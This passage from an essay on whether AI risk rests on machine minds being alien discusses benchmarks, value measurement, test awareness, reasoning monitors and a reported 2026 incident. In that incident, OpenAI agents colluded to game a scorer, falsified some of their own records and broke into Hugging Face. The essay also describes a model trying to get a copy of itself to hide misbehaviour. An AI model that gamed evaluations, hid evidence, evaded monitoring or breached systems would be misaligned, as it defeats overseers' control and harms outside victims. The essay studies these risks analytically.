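Test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some differences that METR had itself acknowledged: a computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't debug a self-contained program probably can't run a software company. But the differences matter for safety, because the Hugging Face agents worked in a group of hundreds, and testing agents alone would not have measured what they could do together.

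OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users.

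In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that the gap is large. But part of it may arise because people are estimating the time different workers would need. METR's two-hour tasks are ones a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

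In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results support the assessors' method because they show testers finding a weakness that the earlier tasks missed, but tasks that call for judgment also make the scores more dependent on human opinion.

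### Measuring values

Researchers can measure a model's goals by asking what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving somebody's life, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour whichever comes first.

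They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and some random variation σ², and the chance that the AI prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the AI should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities fits, as when the AI prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, then it has no consistent preferences to measure.

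Larger models made more consistent choices, and utility functions fitted those choices better. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a preference its developers are very unlikely to have specified.

These numbers may reflect the question as much as the model. A person who has to choose between saving a stranger in Ohio and one in Osaka might say it makes no difference. A model allowed to answer only with a letter can't give that answer, so a slight leaning towards one place name may look like a moral view. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested several models' cultural preferences in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that minor changes in question format could alter the results greatly. Consistent answers to one kind of question are good evidence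 of how a model will answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how GPT-4o would ration medicine if it ran a hospital.

Researchers can instead study what a model does when people use it. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took about 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from a week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to do more than state facts, and used a language model to identify the values that Claude's replies expressed, which came to 3,307. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others appeared mainly in particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

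The researchers also found a few clusters of replies that expressed dominance or amorality. They suspected that users had tricked Claude into giving these replies, so the method can help to find such tricks. However, Claude also did the labelling, and it may be biased towards labelling Claude's replies as helpful. Developers also can't use the method before releasing a model.

Pachocki distinguishes whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has given it from whether it sticks to decent principles when the goal is unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. Ordinary conversations provide a lot of evidence about the first but much less about the second.

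### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The Hugging Face break-in provided evidence of the second kind. In August 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to work out why the agents had broken in (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

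OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. It meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many worked together to trick the program that scored the exercises, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. One reason is that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact, days before the attack. Another is that they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had got an answer by improper means. That belief was apparently false, since OpenAI seems never to have put such a check in place.

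This is an example of the intentional stance. A false belief combined with a goal explains why agents that already had the answers would attack another company, while a desire for the answers doesn't. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest, so they weren't all acting only in their own interest. The investigators could reach these conclusions without deciding whether the agents were conscious or how alien they were.

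The evidence had flaws. The three investigators had far too much of it to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. The agents under investigation had also studied how to falsify their own records, and had succeeded on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators checked. The investigators were also explaining an attack after it had happened, which is much easier than predicting one.

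### Systems that recognise a test

Clever Hans's questioners gave him cues by accident. A machine mind may pick up cues about its wider situation, including signs that it is being tested. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness". A system doesn't need to be very clever to cause trouble this way. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory test conditions and ran the full pollution controls only then, and the cars passed for years. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

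In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published experiments with OpenAI on models that act covertly against instructions. During one experimental training run at OpenAI, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. These figures leave out cases in which the model recognised the test without writing it down. When the researchers altered some models' reasoning to make them more aware of the test, the models acted covertly less often, and making them less aware had the opposite effect. A model can therefore pass partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

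OpenAI later based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Better training may well explain this large improvement, but some of it might be due to the model recognising the test, and we can't tell from the percentages how much each contributed.

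METR had foreseen the difficulty when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's reports gave some reason for this concern, describing behaviour such as the model's attempts to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

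On METR's view, what a model does can still count in its favour. A clean test result counts for a lot only if a model that was hiding something would probably have failed the same test. METR thinks a conventional test before release can't settle whether it would have, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

### Reading the written reasoning

An assessor who can read a model's chain of thought doesn't have to rely only on its actions. A system usually has to plan in order to cheat on a long task, and reasoning models do much of their planning in writing. OpenAI tries to reward its models for results without rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, so that they have no direct incentive to keep bad plans out of it. The investigation of the Hugging Face agents relied heavily on their written reasoning.

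Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so the separation between them and the unsupervised reasoning is breaking down. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning.

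*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure the last of these by making the model answer without written reasoning. Its 50 per cent horizon under this condition is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is uncertain because the model now solves nearly all the available tasks. The researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In half an hour, a person can decide whether to cheat in an exam, and roughly how. An assessor who finds no plan in Astra's written reasoning can therefore be less sure that there wasn't one, though it doesn't follow that Astra makes plans of this sort.

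A model's written reasoning can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers was. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that models might use distinctions that match no human concept. If they do, a monitor could overlook them.

### One record, two goals

Even honest behaviour and complete records may not reveal a system's goals. Suppose a company tests an AI bookkeeper by planting errors in the accounts, and it reports every one. Its goal may be to report all errors, or only those that somebody else could find. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in every test, because the testers can score it only on errors they know about. The bookkeeper's behaviour would depend on which goal it had if it came across a fraud that nobody else would notice.

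Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). To infer what an agent wants from its behavior, an observer also has to assume something about how it makes mistakes. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one that wants to lose but always picks the move least likely to make it lose. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer choose between the two, because they are about equally simple.

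We constantly make such assumptions about people. If a friend loses at chess and sulks, we conclude that he wanted to win and played badly, because we know how people behave. Those assessing an AI can replace some of this knowledge with experiments. The company could hire auditors to plant a fraud so obscure that the bookkeeper would have good reason to think nobody knew about it. This would distinguish between the two goals, unless the bookkeeper worked out that the fraud had been planted.

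### Three thousand clean trials

Testers often report that a system passed every trial, and from this they can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 0.05, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit.

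A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular system could reach a million uses within a day. That may be fine for a program that suggests recipes, but it would be dreadful for one that can transfer money. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also overstates how much most real tests show. If the 3,000 trials are 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is nearly 10 per cent. Or suppose the system recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 trials measure how often it fails when it treats the situation as real, so the limit on that rate rises to 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a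 million uses. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on that rate.

All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is where the system's unfamiliarity matters again. No trial matches real use exactly, so a tester has to know which differences matter. Someone who passes a driving test in Leeds can drive in Bristol, and we know this because we know which changes affect human drivers, such as ice, and which don't, such as the colour of the buses. With language models, the important differences can be surprising. In the insecure-code experiment, it mattered whether the user had mentioned a class. Assessors can measure what a system does in their tests without any view about how strange it is. To extend the result to other situations, they need some idea of how this kind of system generalises, which is what people know least about.

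### How assessors can reply

Assessors can reply that they don't need to predict real use if they can sample it. In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a few users with limited permissions, then to more. If the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the first 10,000 real uses will produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. Staged release works well for failures that people can see and repair, but much less well for a fraud that nobody notices. As with the employee and the petty cash, good conduct in the early stages is also only partial evidence of how the system will behave in the last.

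Developers can also monitor a model after release. OpenAI found the incidents it shared with METR by monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of those incidents would have been hard to stage in a test. Monitoring helps most when someone can act before the harm spreads. If an attack is over in ten minutes, a record of it is useful mainly for preventing later attacks.

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could help when behaviour does not reveal a model's goals. The honest bookkeeper and the one that reports only what others could find may act alike in every test, but they presumably compute something different when they come across an obscure fraud. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its activations. Such a monitor might look for patterns like the toxic persona one in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's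 researchers found by studying a model they already knew was misbehaving. Monitoring for that pattern could give early warning about a later model, provided that model represents its bad characters in a similar way.

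## Does the case for caution need the premise at all?

In 1960, when nobody could build a mind that might be called alien, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned readers of *Science* with the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised that if a machine works too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. If warnings like this are sound, people may have good reasons for caution about AI even if machine minds aren't strange.

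### Getting what you asked for

Suppose a bottle costs $1 to make and sells for $2, and customers want 1,000 a week. If the factory can make only 800 a week, running at full capacity earns a profit of $800, and "make as many bottles as possible" looks like a perfect instruction. If better machinery raises output to 3,000, the factory spends $3,000, takes in $2,000 and loses $1,000 every week. The instruction was wrong from the start, but the owner couldn't have learned this from his profits until the factory became more capable.

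Wiener remarked that trouble is likely when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose, but he blamed incomplete communication, which is also common between people. People can also cause harm when they understand each other. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo knew what their customers wanted, but opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for because managers pressed them to meet sales targets.

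In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell illustrates the difficulty of stating exactly what we want with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the longer argument that Russell, Bostrom and others build on this difficulty. In their argument, people give an AI system a goal that is slightly wrong because they can't specify the right one. The system adopts instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, and may improve itself until it is far more capable than people. When people notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system resists, and by then they can't overcome it.

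Several of these steps are doubtful, but none requires the system to be unlike us. Being like us would help at the first step, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. A foreman told to make as many bottles as possible would probably notice that the warehouse was full and ring the owner. A modern language model would also know that factories exist to sell bottles. With such systems, explaining what we want is less difficult than getting them to act on it.

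### People who want to do harm

Some people will deliberately give machines terrible objectives. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and others easily repurposed an AI drug-discovery system to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system didn't need a will of its own to do this, and the more reliably a machine obeys its user, the more useful it is to someone who wants to poison people.

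In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers deliberate misuse the strongest answer to people who dismiss the dangers of AI. He argues that someone might fix any particular design fault, but it seems that nothing could be done about a person who sets out to build a dangerous AI. This goes too far, because companies can limit who uses their most capable models, suppliers can check orders for dangerous materials, and police can arrest people. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon also takes further work. Still, he is right that the possibility of misuse doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds.

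Pachocki thinks misuse and loss of control will become harder to tell apart. If someone trains a very capable agent to do harm, it is likely to go beyond what its operator intended, perhaps into much more malicious behaviour. A criminal who wanted to extort money from one hospital could end up with an agent that attacks hospitals in general.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI companies' own agents reached outside systems without authorisation, and the companies disclosed at least six cases by the end of September:

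- Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency.
- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident by 9 September, according to Reuters.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

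The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", since no human knew about the attack or approved it. But the agents never copied their parameters out of OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still stop them by switching those computers off. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes the role of the people in charge. Recorded Future agrees that the attack should put security staff on alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave.

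These accounts suggest different remedies. Developers need better training methods if the main fault was in the agents, but they need stronger containment and someone to watch the agents if it was in how OpenAI ran the test. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, thinks every company should reconsider how it secures its agents. In *OpenAI models went rogue*, Arnold and Llerena call for a public agency that can fully investigate such incidents. People can accept all of these recommendations without deciding whether the agents think as we do.

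The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet contain their agents reliably. They are much weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use, because in the Hugging Face case developers had given the agents hacking exercises. An agent that handles invoices might never do anything similar.

### AI as an ordinary technology

People who favour less caution can also make their case without discussing what machine minds are like. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticise both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They regard it as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society and still be normal. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

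Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the different speeds at which people invent a method, turn it into useful products, and adopt those products. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly. Electric motors similarly did little for factories' productivity until owners rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exams and benchmarks are poor guides to economic effects.

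Slow adoption would give people time to find faults before much depended on AI, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly take over hospitals or courts. It is less reassuring about computer break-ins, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's internal test and the victim hadn't adopted the AI involved. Criminals can also use AI without waiting for a regulator to approve it.

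In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They thought one product was too little evidence to change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same standard, one impressive model shouldn't refute their view. A long run of results could count against it, especially if AI agents begin to do consequential work much sooner than they predict.

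In May, Thompson (2026) stressed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they had never called AI boring or unimportant. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want that, but their wishes have no bearing on whether hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

### Libraries, markets and Peter Rabbit

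In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that large models are agents in any important sense. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price summarises a huge amount about what people want and what goods cost to make, though each buyer and seller knows only a little of it. A large model similarly summarises human writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

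Farrell and colleagues think we mistake this technology for a mind because people have always passed on information through invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and chatbots continue that tradition. Real agents, they argue, can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They concede that an artificial system might do all this one day, but in March 2025 they considered existing systems very far from it.

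That last judgment now looks outdated. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by experimenting, which involves at least the first two of these abilities. It is less clear that Astra devises new goals of its own. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* in May, before Astra's release. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They think AI may be very important, but as another stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago.

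This argument does depend on what AI systems are like, because it denies that they are the kind of thing that could have aims. It also supports a good deal of caution. Farrell and colleagues point out that central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. That resembles Wiener's factory, although central banks are not alien minds. They add that earlier social technologies became safer only because people worked to create libel laws, deposit insurance and other protections. They also worry about job losses, cultural uniformity and the power of the companies that own the models.

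The writer Venkatesh Rao draws a similar line in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He dismisses special fears of AI as philosophical nonsense because they depend on "super" versions of poorly understood human traits such as consciousness or intentionality. He accepts ordinary engineering risks, including killer drones and trading algorithms that lose billions. His criticism weakens the fear that a machine will come to resent us, but not Wiener's argument, which needs only a machine and someone who gives it the wrong instruction.

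### Which objections depend on the machine

Swoboda and colleagues examine three arguments that sceptics often make in the press. They depend on what AI is like to very different degrees.

The distraction argument doesn't depend on whether machine minds are novel. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype, gives technology executives too much influence and draws politicians away from present harms such as bias and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Even if the critics were right about the public debate, it wouldn't follow that the risk was small.

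According to the argument from human frailty, serious AI risks come from careless designers, gullible users and malicious governments, so we should deal with those failings instead of studying AI takeovers. This assumes that AI adds no danger of its own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several competent research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could count the lack of coordination between the groups as human frailty too. But by that standard every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

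According to the checkpoint argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Whether this works depends on how capable the AI is, and hardly at all on how strange it is. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could reliably switch off a superintelligence, because it would foresee the attempt and might have copied itself elsewhere. They think deciding not to build one is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. They are pessimistic about cooperation because no leading company joined a proposed six-month pause in 2023. By September 2026, Kahn had reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training, which is some evidence against their pessimism, though one company's pause is far from an agreement among all of them.

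Academic writing about extinction more often brings in claims about machine minds. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI as an existential risk and found that speculative and human-like pictures of AI prevailed. One paper, for example, predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". This is nearly the opposite of the argument from unfamiliarity, because the danger comes from the machine having fears like ours. Bareis and colleagues also found that few of the papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They collected the papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

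### Are aliens a fair comparison?

Even people who have other arguments for caution often explain them by comparing AI to aliens. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objects that such comparisons give people a detailed picture of AI without any evidence that it is accurate. He also thinks people choose them selectively. Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could tear your face off as an adult, and Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever.

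The example of a chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature can turn on its owner, but not that AI probably will. Barnett says that to support a claim about probability, someone would have to collect all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones, and see how often things went wrong. He expects future AI systems to learn from human data, share many of our concepts and live among us in roles that people designed for them. He presents this as what he expects, not as an argument.

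Some commenters replied that Barnett's picture was itself a comparison, since systems "born directly into our society" sound like children. Others said that people can hardly think about new things without comparisons. A physics textbook may compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, and readers accept this even though a field isn't made of string. On this view, we should ask whether a comparison supports the particular point someone is making, not whether the two things are alike overall. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Barnett says.

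One reply was that aliens are a good comparison because we know nothing about them. People can imagine friendly aliens as easily as hostile ones, so the comparison shouldn't make anyone overconfident. Comparing future systems to today's chatbots might make them overconfident, because they may assume those systems will behave in familiar ways. Barnett answered that "alien" is much less neutral than that, because it suggests a creature with no shared history or concepts, and often a Hollywood invader.

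The commenter wanted the word to express novelty, but Barnett is right that it also suggests alienness. Language models share a history with us because they learned from our writing. Someone who means that nobody knows how a new system will behave can say so and cite an experiment. The insecure-code result is better evidence of how training can go wrong than comparisons with chimpanzees.

### Pachocki's argument without the alien

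Pachocki's essay has an alien in its title, so it is a good test of how much the premise contributes. Suppose we delete his claim about the origin of machine intelligence, and with it the inference that a machine may not extend principles to new cases as a person would. Most of the argument remains:

- **Unsolved generalisation.** Developers still have no satisfactory theory of it, and their training methods are fragile. Pachocki thinks that in recent security incidents a model from another company probably bent its reasoning to reach its goal.
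- **Weakening monitoring.** Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they will do. This would matter just as much if they reasoned exactly like people.
- **Speed.** Capability may rise faster than developers can improve their training and checks, particularly if AI does more of the research.

Pachocki's worries about cyberattacks and engineered pathogens also remain without the premise. These points are enough to support his call for a slowdown. Even *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a sympathetic commentary, begins its list of his key points with the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, its expected self-improvement and the world's lack of preparation.

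When a new employee refuses to lie to customers, we expect her to refuse to forge their signatures too, and we don't test her on it. Under Pachocki's premise, we shouldn't make the same assumption about a machine. Without the premise, a developer could presume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere, as a decent person would, until someone shows otherwise.

The case for caution about present models does not need the premise that machine minds are novel. The Hugging Face agents kept to one limit and ignored another, and anyone can see a reason for caution in that without knowing how language models are made. The premise matters more for a model that nobody has tested yet, because there is no such evidence about it.

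How much the default matters also depends on the stakes. Suppose a person who keeps one rule has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a closely related one, while a new model might have a 50 per cent chance. By the earlier inequality, if an unsupervised failure would cost 1,000 times as much as supervision, the developer should supervise the system even if it generalises like a person. If a failure would cost only five times as much, supervision is justified only when the chance of failure exceeds about 17 per cent, which requires the system to be less predictable than a person. The premise therefore matters most when supervision costs a lot compared with the harm it might prevent.

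Without the premise, Pachocki also loses part of another point. He says machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to ours, so it is hard to know exactly how capable a system is, and a system could become dangerous without matching every human ability. But researchers have measured machines' uneven abilities directly, so he doesn't need to infer them from the machines' origin.

### Familiar minds with too much power

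In September 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler and came away thinking he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Within six months Hitler had broken his promises and occupied Prague. Chamberlain had thousands of years of recorded experience with human rulers to draw on. The Khmer Rouge leaders were also ordinary human beings, with families and organic drives, and in under four years they caused the deaths of roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's people.

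So a mind like ours isn't necessarily safe. Being human does limit rulers in some ways, because they get old and need other people to carry out their orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Pachocki worries about extreme concentration of power in a world where a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. A ruler with a perfectly obedient AI might not need an army that could change sides. The danger would then come from a human mind, and better control over the AI could make it worse.

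These cases show that a strong case for caution requires neither novelty nor alienness. A badly chosen objective, a malicious user or an ordinary tyrant can be enough. Novelty isn't sufficient either. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017, was new, and its style surprised grandmasters, but it could only play board games.

Novelty aggravates existing risks. If a system already has the ability and opportunity to do serious harm, its lack of a track record makes it harder to foresee its mistakes and to know which tests would reveal them. Alienness can make this worse, because people can no longer rely on the system to respect limits they never thought to mention.
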